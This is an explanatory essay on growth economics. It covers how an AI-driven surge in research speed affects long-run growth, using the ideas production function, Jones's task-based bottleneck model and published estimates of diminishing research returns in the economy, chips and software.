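# Economic growth after the initial surge when AI speeds up research

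## How past discoveries affect future ones: the equation and the terms

Economic growth is the annual rise in what an economy produces. For a few years it can come from more people in work or more machines per worker. Over generations it depends mainly on new ideas, such as better seeds, better chips or a better way to run a warehouse. GDP per person, the value of a country's output divided by its population, has grown by about 2 percent a year in the United States for the past 150 years. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2021) tries to explain this rate by examining where ideas come from and what determines how fast they arrive. Artificial intelligence now does some of the work of finding new ideas. If it makes research several times faster this year, will growth still be faster in thirty years?

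Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe economists as far from a consensus on AI and growth. Economists disagree about both the size of the initial surge and what follows it. Growth theory can help with the second question, because economists debated how one generation's discoveries affect the next's for decades before language models could be used in research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary innovations, whose boost to productivity growth fades once the market is saturated, from "inventions in the method of invention", which make research itself more efficient and have long-lasting effects. AI used in research would belong to the second group. But "long-lasting" could mean two decades or forever, and distinguishing between them requires an equation.

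### Levels, growth rates and ideas

The research outcome, A, is the accumulated level of whatever the research improves. It may be narrow or broad. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from Charles Jones, allows it to be the productivity of one production process, survival with one heart ailment, or the productivity of a whole economy. He writes it as Z. The research input, R, is the effective quantity of people, machines and computing power working on the problem at a given time.

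The growth rate of A depends on its level as well as on how much is added each year. Suppose a small area of a chip holds 100 million transistors and engineers fit in 35 million more in a year. The growth rate is 35 percent. If they add another 35 million the next year, growth falls to 26 percent because the base is now 135 million. So if a laboratory uses AI to double its yearly output of results, its growth rate stays doubled only while the base stays the same.

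The usual stand-in for A in a whole economy is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. It is imperfect because TFP also rises when workers and capital move to where they are more productive, even without any new ideas.

Ideas matter so much in the long run because any number of people can use one at once. Economists call this property nonrivalry. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) illustrates it with a hard disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output of storage, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, it would have doubled every input and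 tripled its output of storage.

When more workers arrive, each has a smaller share of the capital stock but the same access to ideas. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, A. In Charles Jones's simplest model, output per person is proportional to A^σ, so if A grows at 1 percent a year, output per person grows at σ percent a year.

### The ideas production function

What remains is to say how fast A rises. The ideas production function gives the new results per year:

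dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The term on the left is the yearly addition to A. R^λ is the contribution of current research effort. The exponent λ, the parallel-research parameter, determines how much results increase when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the results. Usually some of the extra effort overlaps, as when two teams work on the same molecule, so λ is below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the input raises the flow of results by only 41 percent.

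The term A^(1−β) represents the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Earlier results help later ones, as calculus helps an engineer and a good microscope helps a biologist. But people also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which leaves harder ones. The difficulty parameter β reflects the balance between these two effects. Many papers write the exponent as φ, so φ = 1−β.

If β is below 1, the help from past results wins in absolute terms: a given team adds more to A each year when A is already high. If β is above 1, the same team adds less. Neither of these is yet a statement about the growth rate. For that, divide both sides by A:

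g = R^λ · A^(−β)

The dividing line is now β = 0. When β is above 0, every rise in A lowers the growth rate unless research input rises to compensate. If β is 3, doubling A cuts the growth rate to an eighth for the same research input. If β is 0.2, it cuts the rate by about 13 percent. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries make researchers more productive, but growth still slows because their productivity rises proportionally less than A does.

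The initial surge, m, is the factor by which AI immediately multiplies the rate of progress, before A has changed, so g becomes m · R^λ · A^(−β). The surge can also be written as a jump in R, because AI systems are research input. If effective input rises by a factor of k, then m = k^λ. Either way, A^(−β) starts to shrink as soon as results accumulate, which works against the surge.

### Constant research, and three possible histories

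The way past discoveries slow later ones is easiest to see when research input is constant. If A initially grows by 2 percent a year and the same number of equally capable researchers keep working indefinitely, the time they need for each doubling of A depends only on β.

| β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
| 0 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
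| −1 | 25 years | 12.5 years | about 6 years |

If β is 1, A gains the same absolute amount every year, so its growth rate falls towards zero. If β is 0, the growth rate stays constant. If β is −1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 50 years, so A passes any finite number before then. Economists have debated all three cases.

Romer assumed that β is zero. In his model the number of new designs each year is proportional to the human capital in research (roughly, the schooling and experience of the researchers) times the stock of existing designs. He reasoned that an engineer today may have spent the same number of years in training as an engineer a century ago, yet she produces more because she can draw on everything people worked out in between. He also had a technical motive. Alwyn Young recalls in *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998) that in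 earlier models, where researchers' productivity did not keep up with productivity elsewhere, labour moved out of research into production and growth stopped. Romer's assumption prevented this. He acknowledged that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model". He considered it an empirical question whether opportunities for research were running out, and in 1990 he saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

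If β is zero, then g = R^λ, so an economy with more researchers should grow permanently faster, and its growth rate should climb as the population rises. Economists call this the scale effect. Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrial countries contradicts it. In Young's summary, the number of scientists and engineers in research in the major OECD economies had risen several-fold over a few decades, while TFP growth had stayed constant or declined. Jones made a more general argument in a companion paper, *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). US growth rates show no large persistent changes, so the factors said to permanently affect the growth rate must not have changed that way either, or their effects must have cancelled out. Research effort did have a large persistent increase, and a cancellation would be a strange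 coincidence.

Jones's remedy was to keep Romer's model and let β be positive. Rising research effort is then consistent with a flat growth rate, since it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same percentage gain. Young objected that growth in Jones's model ends without an expanding market, so the model gets rid of the scale effect "by purging all long-run growth". This describes the mathematics accurately, and Jones does not deny it. Whether it counts against the model depends on whether the theory should produce growth without any increase in research effort, and no modern economy has yet provided a test of whether such growth occurs.

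Young and others, including Pietro Peretto, and Philippe Aghion with Peter Howitt, looked for a way to remove the scale effect while keeping β at zero. They proposed that research spreads across more products as a market grows. Young took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who noted in 1935 that many different inventions can serve the same purpose. A 1901 book, for example, contained 20 mechanisms that did the job of James Watt's guide for a piston rod. Each new kind of product needs its own team to improve it, so total research rises while research per product stays the same, and so does the growth rate. Economists call these models fully endogenous because growth can continue without population growth, and decisions within the economy, such as how many people go into research, can permanently change its rate. Models like Jones's, in which long-run growth needs growing research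 input, are called semi-endogenous.

*Growth*, a short comparison of the theories by Charles Jones (1998), sets out a simplified fully endogenous model in which growth in quality is proportional to the number of researchers per product. In that model, an AI system that tripled each researcher's productivity would permanently triple growth in quality. In Young's own version, however, a subsidy that cuts the cost of all innovation in the same proportion leads to more products and leaves the growth rate unchanged. By the same logic, AI would have to help more with improving products than with launching them to raise growth.

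The fully endogenous models face a theoretical objection and an empirical one. Jones's comparison shows that they require the number of products to rise exactly in proportion to the population. If it rises more slowly, research per product grows and the scale effect returns. If it rises faster, research per product dwindles and long-run growth again depends on population. Later, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb examined individual technologies and firms, where β should be zero if these models are right. Jones's 2021 review reports that they found a positive β essentially everywhere they looked, from chips to corn yields. Jones is a party to the dispute, but the finding directly tests the assumption, and the rest of the procedure treats a positive β as the normal case.

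Few have argued that β is negative in the actual economy. In Jones's 1998 comparison, negative β appears as a region of parameter values where growth explodes. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider the idea because some writers on AI expect a "singularity", which can mean unbounded economic growth in finite time. The best historical argument for taking acceleration seriously uses a longer record than the twentieth century. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that steady exponential growth is itself a recent anomaly, and that world growth clearly sped up with the Industrial Revolution. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over most of human history larger populations had grown faster, as if more people had produced more ideas, which in turn helped feed more people. Jones notes that this record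 is also consistent with his own model, in which β is positive, because acceleration can come from A raising R. A world in which AI improves AI might restore that loop.

### Steady growth, and what a surge leaves behind

Research input has not been constant in practice. Let it grow at a rate n, and ask when the growth rate of A can stay put. Since g = R^λ · A^(−β), the two factors have to offset each other exactly. R^λ grows at the rate λn. A^β grows at the rate βg. They cancel when λn = βg, which gives

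g = λ · n / β

Growth at this constant rate is the balanced growth path. If research input grows by 3 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3, then A grows by 1 percent a year. The economy moves toward this path from either side. When growth is above this rate, A^β rises faster than R^λ and growth slows, and when it is below, A^β rises more slowly than R^λ and growth speeds up.

Neither the initial surge m nor the level of R appears in the formula, so a one-time improvement in research, however big, does not change the long-run growth rate as long as β is positive and n is unchanged. It does change the level of A along the path. A permanent 1 percent increase in research input eventually raises A by λ/β percent, a ratio known as the return to research. A surge that multiplies the rate of progress by m eventually raises A by a factor of m^(1/β), compared with a world without the surge. Tripling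 the speed of research eventually makes A 44 percent higher if β is 3 and 243 times as high if β is 0.2, though the economy takes far longer to get there in the second case.

A level effect is a lasting rise in the level of A or income that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. Level effects can be large and last for decades. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Charles Jones breaks down the 2 percent annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s. Rising education accounts for 0.5 points, a larger share of people in work for 0.2, a better allocation of talent and resources for 0.3, a rising share of the workforce in research for 0.7, and population growth for 0.3. In his framework, only the contribution from population growth can go on forever, because nobody can spend more than a whole life in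 school and no country can employ more than all its workers in research. On these numbers, level effects have accounted for more than 80 percent of US growth for two generations. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, had already concluded from rising education and research intensity that the US economy was far from its steady state.

After the thirty years in the opening question, growth could easily still be above its old rate but falling back toward that rate. How quickly it falls depends mostly on β.

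In the formula, long-run growth goes to zero if research input stops growing, and A approaches a ceiling if research input shrinks. Jones works this out for a declining population, which is a real prospect because fertility in the high-income countries as a group is already below replacement. If A starts out growing at 1 percent a year and research input falls by 1 percent a year, with λ at 1 and β at 3, A levels off about 59 percent above its present level. Even with β at zero, it levels off at 2.7 times its present level. The human part of R may be about to stop growing when a surge from AI arrives, so growth may not return to its old rate afterward.

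An AI surge can end in one of three ways. Growth may return to the balanced rate with A at a higher level, as happens when AI multiplies research once and β is positive. Benjamin Jones expects something like this for economy-wide productivity and for chips, since the evidence in both cases puts β above zero, and he concludes that a surge in AI capability will probably have larger effects initially than in the long run. Growth may instead settle at a higher rate, which requires n to rise permanently, for instance because AI researchers run on computing power that grows faster than the scientific workforce ever did. If n goes from 3 to 6 percent, balanced growth doubles. Or growth may keep rising, if β is negative or if a higher A adds enough to research input to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. According to Trammell and Korinek, automating research alone may speed up growth or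 may leave it bounded.

Projecting growth requires determining which of these applies to the case at hand. This involves measuring the initial surge in the field concerned, estimating β and λ from the field's history, and calculating the path of growth from there. The projection also has to account for feedbacks: whether AI research can keep speeding itself up, whether higher output funds more research, and whether reliance on AI weakens the knowledge that later researchers need. The remaining steps are to translate research outcomes into GDP and test the result against data.

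## Measuring the initial surge: how much AI can speed up a research field

How much AI speeds up a field depends on how much of the work it can do and how well it does it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold finds the shapes of proteins far more cheaply than people can. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones argues that AlphaFold still won't make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times faster. Developing a drug takes many more steps after the protein's shape is known, and those steps involve experiments.

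Jones's task model puts numbers on this argument. It gives the initial surge, m.

### Research as a list of tasks

Benjamin Jones divides the research in a field into tasks. For a cancer drug, these include identifying a mutation, working out the structure of the protein involved, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. The idea that machines take over production task by task goes back to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, and Aghion and colleagues added bottlenecks to it. Jones applies it to a research team with a fixed budget. He counts microscopes and centrifuges as machines, as well as AI.

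A research team gives a task to a machine only if the machine's cost advantage, its output per dollar divided by a researcher's, is at least 1. Suppose a researcher who earns $80 an hour labels 40 images an hour, and a machine that costs $2 an hour labels 100. A dollar buys half an image from the researcher and 50 from the machine, so the machine's cost advantage is 100.

The model then needs three quantities. γ is the share of tasks where machines pass this test. C is their average cost advantage on those tasks. θ, the bottleneck parameter, determines how far a good result on one task can make up for a poor result on another. If r is the output of a task, effective research input is

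R = [average of r^θ over all tasks]^(1/θ)

With θ = 1, R is the ordinary average of the task outputs. With θ = −1, it is the harmonic average, which stays close to the smallest values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, R approaches the output of the weakest task. If every task has an output of 1 and then half of them become infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic average only rises to 2. Jones assumes that θ is negative because one missing part can make the whole fail, as with a rocket that has no engine. Many economists use the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1−θ), so θ = −1 means σ = 0.5.

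### From tasks to a speed-up

A team with a fixed budget makes the most progress when an extra dollar would add the same amount of progress on any task. When θ = −1, this means spending on each task is proportional to the square root of the cost of a unit of its output.

In a field where AI does half the tasks at a hundredth of the human cost, each AI task gets a tenth as much money as each human task. The AI half then takes 9 percent of the budget and the human half takes 91 percent, up from 50 percent before. Researchers can buy 1.8 times as much of every human task and 18 times as much of every AI task. The harmonic average of these is 3.3, so research runs 3.3 times as fast.

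The same steps for any γ, C and θ give

m = [γ · C^(−θ/(θ−1)) + 1 − γ]^(−(θ−1)/θ)

The comparison is with machines that only match human cost, so m is 1 when C is 1. With θ = −1 the formula simplifies to m = (γ/√C + 1 − γ)^(−2), which gives these speed-ups:

| Share of tasks AI does (γ) | C = 10 | C = 100 | Unlimited C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |

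The last column gives the upper limit on m. Once AI tasks cost nothing, only the human tasks limit the team's output, and m cannot exceed 1/(1−γ)². When AI does half the tasks, the limit is 4, twice the harmonic average above, because the team also moves the money it saves to the human tasks and doubles their output.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) starts from a similar figure, that 90 percent of scientific labour is routine, and concludes that AI can speed up research at most about tenfold. It uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slow part of a program limits the speed of the whole. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90 percent of scientific labour is routine, the law explains why he predicted years rather than months.

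The ceilings of 10 and 100 differ because the two models treat the remaining tenth of the work differently. In Jones's model, the team can spend ten times as much on it and get ten times as much done. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, that tenth consists of insights that have to come one after another, so extra money doesn't speed them up. Anyone who uses the higher ceiling for a field assumes that more people could do the remaining work in parallel.

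Jones's equation also sets λ, the parallel-research parameter, to 1. If research efforts overlap so that λ is 0.5, the speed-up falls from 3.3 to 1.8 and the ceiling from 100 to 10.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei suggested in 2024 that people should discuss the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. In Jones's model, a small increase in machines' productivity at first raises the rate of progress by the percentage increase times machines' share of research spending. If that share is a third, a 1 percent increase saves a third of a percent of the budget, which the team can spend on more research of every kind. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in US and OECD statistics, which leaves at most a third for machines. Jones notes that much of this third goes on buildings and materials that AI can't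 obviously replace.

Machines' share of the research budget falls as they improve. Their tasks get cheaper, but human tasks limit how much more machine output the team can use, so the team spends most of the savings on people. With γ at 50 percent and θ at −1, machines take 50 percent of the budget when C is 1, 33 percent when it is 4, 9 percent when it is 100 and 1 percent when it is 10,000. Doubling machine productivity therefore speeds up research by 37 percent if C starts at 1, but by less than 6 percent if C starts at 100.

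At that point, giving AI new tasks helps more than making it better at the ones it already does. If AI does half the tasks with a cost advantage of 100, making it infinitely good at them raises m from 3.3 to 4. Extending the same AI to 60 percent of the tasks raises m to 4.7.

Jones uses this to assess Amodei's vision of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI systems working in parallel at 10 to 100 times human speed. He defines AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, which is at the low end of how much the Industrial Revolution sped up growth. In his example, a field with θ = −1 where machines do half the tasks and take a third of the budget, a tenfold speed-up is possible only once AI automates about half of the tasks that people still do. If AI automates 60 percent of them, machines must also become about 100 times as productive. If it automates 80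 percent, machines need to become only ten times as productive. So these AI systems would not transform a field if most of the work that people do there has to happen outside a computer.

To measure a surge from the present, one has to divide m with the new AI by m with the machines already in use. In this example, machines that do half the tasks for a third of the budget must already have a cost advantage of 4, which makes m equal to 1.8 before any new AI arrives. Unlimited improvement would raise m to 4, which is 2.25 times today's speed. This figure assumes that every machine improves, including particle accelerators. If AI can improve only half of the non-labour work, Jones finds that unlimited intelligence speeds up progress by 44 percent.

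### Finding the inputs for a real field

A practitioner starts by choosing the outcome, because the outcome determines the tasks. Finding a protein's shape, curing a certain cancer and lengthening life require very different tasks. DeBardeleben (2026) offers a general list in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, drawn from his work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Scientists review the literature, generate hypotheses, design experiments, write software, run simulations and experiments, analyse the results, validate the conclusions and communicate them.

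The next step is to compare AI and people on each task. Jones proposes that researchers build benchmarks, the standard tests that AI developers use, around the tasks of particular fields. His example is PaperBench, which tests whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers and splits the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. It also records how well people do and how long both take. The best system in 2025 completed 21 percent of the tasks, but this was replication, where someone else has already chosen the question and the method. The tasks that AI does reliably and more cheaply than people make up γ, and the ratio of costs on each gives AI's cost advantage.

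The cost advantages then have to be averaged in a way that depends on θ. Suppose AI is as cost-effective as people on one task and 10,000 times as cost-effective on another. The ordinary average is about 5,000, but with θ = −1, the average used in the formula is 3.9.

Benchmark scores hide the same problem, since they are also ordinary averages. A score of 98 percent on a mathematics exam is very good, but Jones points out that in a research project, errors in the other 2 percent can ruin the whole result. Teams respond by adding checks, which also belong on the list of tasks, whether people or AI do them. Benchmarks can also leave out parts of the job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests of AI research engineering don't capture ambiguous goals or the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model.

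Spending data can serve as a check on γ. If s is the share of the budget that goes to machines, Jones's formulas imply

γ/(1−γ) = s/(1−s) · C^(θ/(θ−1))

With θ = −1 and a cost advantage of 100, a team that spends only 10 percent of its budget on AI uses it for about 53 percent of its tasks. AI's share of spending can therefore greatly understate its share of tasks.

θ is the hardest input to find. The best direct evidence is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They examined how the results of research teams varied with the people on them, in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ came out below zero essentially everywhere, and about −1 in the median field. But the study varied people, and a weak colleague may hold back a project differently from a weak machine. Jones recommends experiments that vary the inputs to individual tasks and measure what happens to the outcome.

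He also suggests two rough tests. The first is whether failure at one task usually ruins the whole project, which would put θ at zero or below. The second is whether progress jumped when an important task became vastly easier. A computer can run a regression with a million observations in seconds, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Economics does not seem to have sped up nearly as much, though Jones says he doesn't know how to measure its progress.

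### How the estimate goes wrong

γ is the share of the budget that would go to the tasks AI can do if machines only matched human cost, so tasks should be weighted by cost rather than counted. Suppose AI can do 80 of the 100 tasks on a list, but those 80 account for 30 percent of the cost. With θ = −1, using the count for γ gives a ceiling of 25, while using the cost share gives a ceiling of about 2. Staff time is a reasonable substitute for cost. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes a catalogue in which Anthropic's researchers sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the time staff spent on it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't reuse the list.

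Treating experiments as cognitive work causes errors of similar size. A laboratory might spend 45 percent of its budget on reading, design, code, analysis and writing, 45 percent on bench experiments and 10 percent on validation. If AI does the first group of tasks with a 100-fold cost advantage, research runs 2.8 times as fast. If the analyst also counts bench experiments as work AI can do, the estimate rises to 28 times.

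DeBardeleben argues that experiments will stay scarce, and considers the objection that very capable AI should also make them easier to choose and interpret, since both involve reasoning. He accepts this, but reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Telescopes have limited observing time, specimens need preparation, and some facilities require a safety review before an instrument can run.

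Mathematics and parts of computer science have no such constraint, because a computer can generate an answer and check it. DeBardeleben's example is a public table of the largest known networks of 126 types, where researchers replaced records 192 times in 2026 up to 7 October. He doesn't claim that AI caused this, and the data for earlier years are incomplete. Even in mathematics, some work stays slow because people have to check it. Many of the 722 AI-written manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with computer-checked proofs, but the others could still contain errors and need human review. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise links the speed-up in each discipline to how far that discipline can remove the bottleneck in validation.

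AI research happens on computers, but it differs from mathematics because its experiments use a great deal of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes experimental computing power among the bottlenecks, alongside human labour.

Finally, many estimates assume a value for θ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula in which θ is zero and cognitive labour has a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70 percent of US research spending. If cognitive labour grows a thousandfold and everything else stays fixed, this formula gives 126 times the research effort. With the same weights and θ = −1, research effort grows only 3.3 times. The 70 percent is also too high for cognitive work alone, since it includes the wages of people who do hands-on laboratory work.

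For AI research, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and computing power can replace each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether the companies bought more computing power per employee when it became cheaper relative to wages. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that the two substitute easily. When they instead measured computing power by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the newest models, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. They could not determine which estimate was right. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

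If these elasticities also applied between tasks, an AI that did half the work with a cost advantage of 100 would speed up research about 65 times in one case and twice in the other. Tadepalli uses a narrower range, from 0 to 0.83 with a baseline of 0.61, drawn mostly from models of AI and growth. Even this leaves a lot open:

| σ | θ | γ = 50%, C = 100 | γ = 50%, ceiling | γ = 90%, C = 100 | γ = 90%, ceiling |
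|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 2.0 | 2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 3.3 | 4 | 28 | 100 |
| 0.61 | −0.64 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 35 | 370 |
| 0.83 | −0.20 | 6.4 | 59 | 52 | 760,000 |

The ceilings vary enormously, but the speed-ups at a cost advantage of 100 vary much less, so a projection that uses a realistic, finite cost advantage C is more trustworthy than one that uses the ceiling.

### When AI's share of the tasks keeps rising

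All these calculations hold γ constant, but people who expect a large surge argue that it is rising. Tadepalli estimates how quickly it is rising for AI research. He uses the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50 percent success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and he estimates how working time is spread over tasks of different lengths. In his baseline estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

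Suppose AI initially does half of the work in a field. People would be left with 20 percent of it after one doubling, 8 percent after two and 3 percent after three. With θ = −1, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 25, then 151, then about 930. METR's data put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, so three doublings would take about 13 months. If Tadepalli is even roughly right, a ceiling calculated from last year's γ is of little use in AI research.

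His estimate depends on strong assumptions. He infers the spread of task lengths from 96 tasks in METR's own test suite, which may not resemble the work of a laboratory. Within his range of uncertainty, a doubling could automate from 30 to 73 percent of the remaining work. A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for a project that one error can ruin. Tadepalli replies that horizons at 80 percent reliability have doubled just as fast. That supports his rate of change, but a stricter standard would still lower the share of work that AI can do today. The horizon measures software and research tasks on a computer, so it is weak evidence of how soon AI could take over bench experiments. DeBardeleben expects automated laboratories to help most where specimens and procedures can be standardised, and much less where the work depends on unique observations or large facilities.

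A rising γ also can't push the speed-up, m, past the cost advantage, C, because m would equal C even if AI did everything. In the example with three doublings, a cost advantage of 100 keeps the actual speed-up at 60 while the ceiling passes 900. Computing power may impose a tighter limit. Tadepalli shows that if computing power is fixed, AI that can do more tasks has to spread it more thinly. If a laboratory's computers can do the work of nine researchers for each one it employs, it can't exceed ten times its human-only speed, however many tasks AI can do. Jones avoids this problem by assuming that prices don't change, which is reasonable while research is about 3 percent of the economy. If many industries adopt AI at once and computing power becomes more expensive, C will fall.

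People may also find new work to do. In her discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall gives the example of particle physics, where computers took over some key tasks and became enormously better at them, but people still do a large share of the important work. Jones adds that new tools can create new human tasks. A projection that raises γ every year should therefore also allow for new tasks.

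## Estimating how quickly discoveries get harder to make

Researchers infer the difficulty parameter, β, from a field's history, because no statistical office measures it. They compare how fast the field's results grow with how fast its research effort grows. If wheat yields rise by the same percentage every year while the number of wheat researchers keeps doubling, each percentage point must be taking more work.

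### Dividing one growth rate by another

On a balanced growth path, the boost from growing research input, λ · g_R, exactly offsets the drag from rising difficulty, β · g_A, where g_R and g_A are the growth rates of R and A. Observed growth rates therefore give the return to research:

λ/β = g_A / g_R

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) apply this ratio to the United States in *Estimating Idea Production*. From 1948 to 2014, TFP grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent. The ratio is 0.27, so a permanent 1 percent increase in research input would eventually raise TFP by about 0.27 percent.

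Research input, R, is the harder of the two to measure because laboratories use people, computers and instruments together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes two ways to combine these inputs into one measure. One is to average their growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending. This works if laboratories divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of progress. A 1 percent increase in an input that takes a third of the budget then raises R by a third of a percent.

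Suppose an AI company spends a third of its research budget on staff and the rest on computing power. In a year, its staff doubles and its computing power grows 3.3-fold. Changes this large need to be averaged using natural logarithms, which are 0.69 for a doubling and 1.19 for a 3.3-fold rise. Their average, weighted by budget share, is 1.03, so research input grows 2.8-fold a year.

The other way is to take the growth of total research spending and subtract the growth of input prices. If spending rises by 20 percent and prices by 5 percent, R rises by about 15 percent. The US figure above uses this method, dividing investment in intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, a stand-in for researchers' wages. In AI, wages are a poor price index because computing power keeps getting cheaper. Deflating by wages alone would understate the growth of research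 input and make the return to research look too high.

### What Bloom and colleagues found

The best-known study of this kind, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), tested the fully endogenous models. If β were zero and λ were 1, research productivity (the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers) would stay constant.

US productivity growth was flat or declining while research input grew by about 5 percent a year, so the growth produced by a given amount of research halved roughly every 13 or 14 years. Charles Jones reports that the aggregate data imply a β of about 3 if λ is 1.

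An aggregate figure could hide fields where research is as productive as ever, so the four economists also compared research effort with chip density, the productivity of corn, cotton, soybean and wheat farming, and deaths from cancer and heart disease. They used individual companies' accounts as well. β ranged from about 0.2 for chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and averaged about 3.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Density grew by a steady 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort. If discoveries had not become harder to make (β = 0), that effort would have raised growth to more than 600 percent a year.

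Research productivity fell by 6 or 7 percent a year in chips, slightly faster than in the whole economy. But β, which measures how much harder research becomes for a given amount of progress, is about 15 times smaller for chips, because they made far more progress for a similar fall in research productivity. Transistor density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2010, rising about 740,000-fold, while research became 18 times harder. This gives a β of about 0.2, since 740,000^0.2 is about 15.

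The choice of cases limits what the study can establish. The four economists reported only cases where they could match research spending to a result. For example, they dropped the falling price of light because they could not add up the research behind electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which all contributed to it.

Erdil and colleagues found a more serious weakness when they fitted the full equation to the same US data instead of dividing two averages. They estimated the return to research at about 0.25, close to the original 0.32. But research input and TFP had risen so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data gave about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations would. The team could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that research had no effect on productivity.

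They conclude that anyone who believes growth in research drove US productivity must believe it for other reasons. Such reasons are easy to find for individual technologies. It would be odd if the money that Intel, Samsung and TSMC spent on chip research had nothing to do with better chips. For the whole economy, a β of about 3 depends on the assumption that researchers cause most productivity growth, and the data do not test that assumption well.

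### Estimates for software

Software suits the method better in one respect. Its outcome has a natural measure, the computing power needed to do a fixed job, and this can fall quickly. Erdil and colleagues estimated the return to research in five kinds of software, alongside the US economy:

| Field | Ratio of growth rates | Estimate from the full equation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
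| Chess engine (Stockfish) | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers (SAT) | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The US estimate assumes that λ is positive, and the ranges in the last four rows are 90 percent intervals.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test changes on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as the measure of research input. Tests grew by 23 percent a year and the engine's efficiency by 55 percent, a ratio of 2.4. The full equation, fitted to 255 measurements of efficiency, gave a return of only 0.83. At that return, 23 percent annual growth in testing would sustain only 19 percent annual growth in efficiency. The simple ratio overstated the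 return because the engine was improving much faster than its research could support in the long run.

The last four rows are based on much less evidence. For each field, the researchers had one average rate of improvement over a period of four to 21 years. They combined it with a very wide initial guess and measured research input by the number of authors publishing on the subject. The rate for logic solvers comes from a remark that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, which the researchers converted into a doubling every two years. Counting authors leaves out the computing power used in experiments. If that grew faster than the number of authors, the estimated returns for computer vision and reinforcement learning are too high.

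*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that if AI automated AI research, the resulting feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Both that paper and its follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, draw on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, and warns that the measures of input and output are very imperfect.

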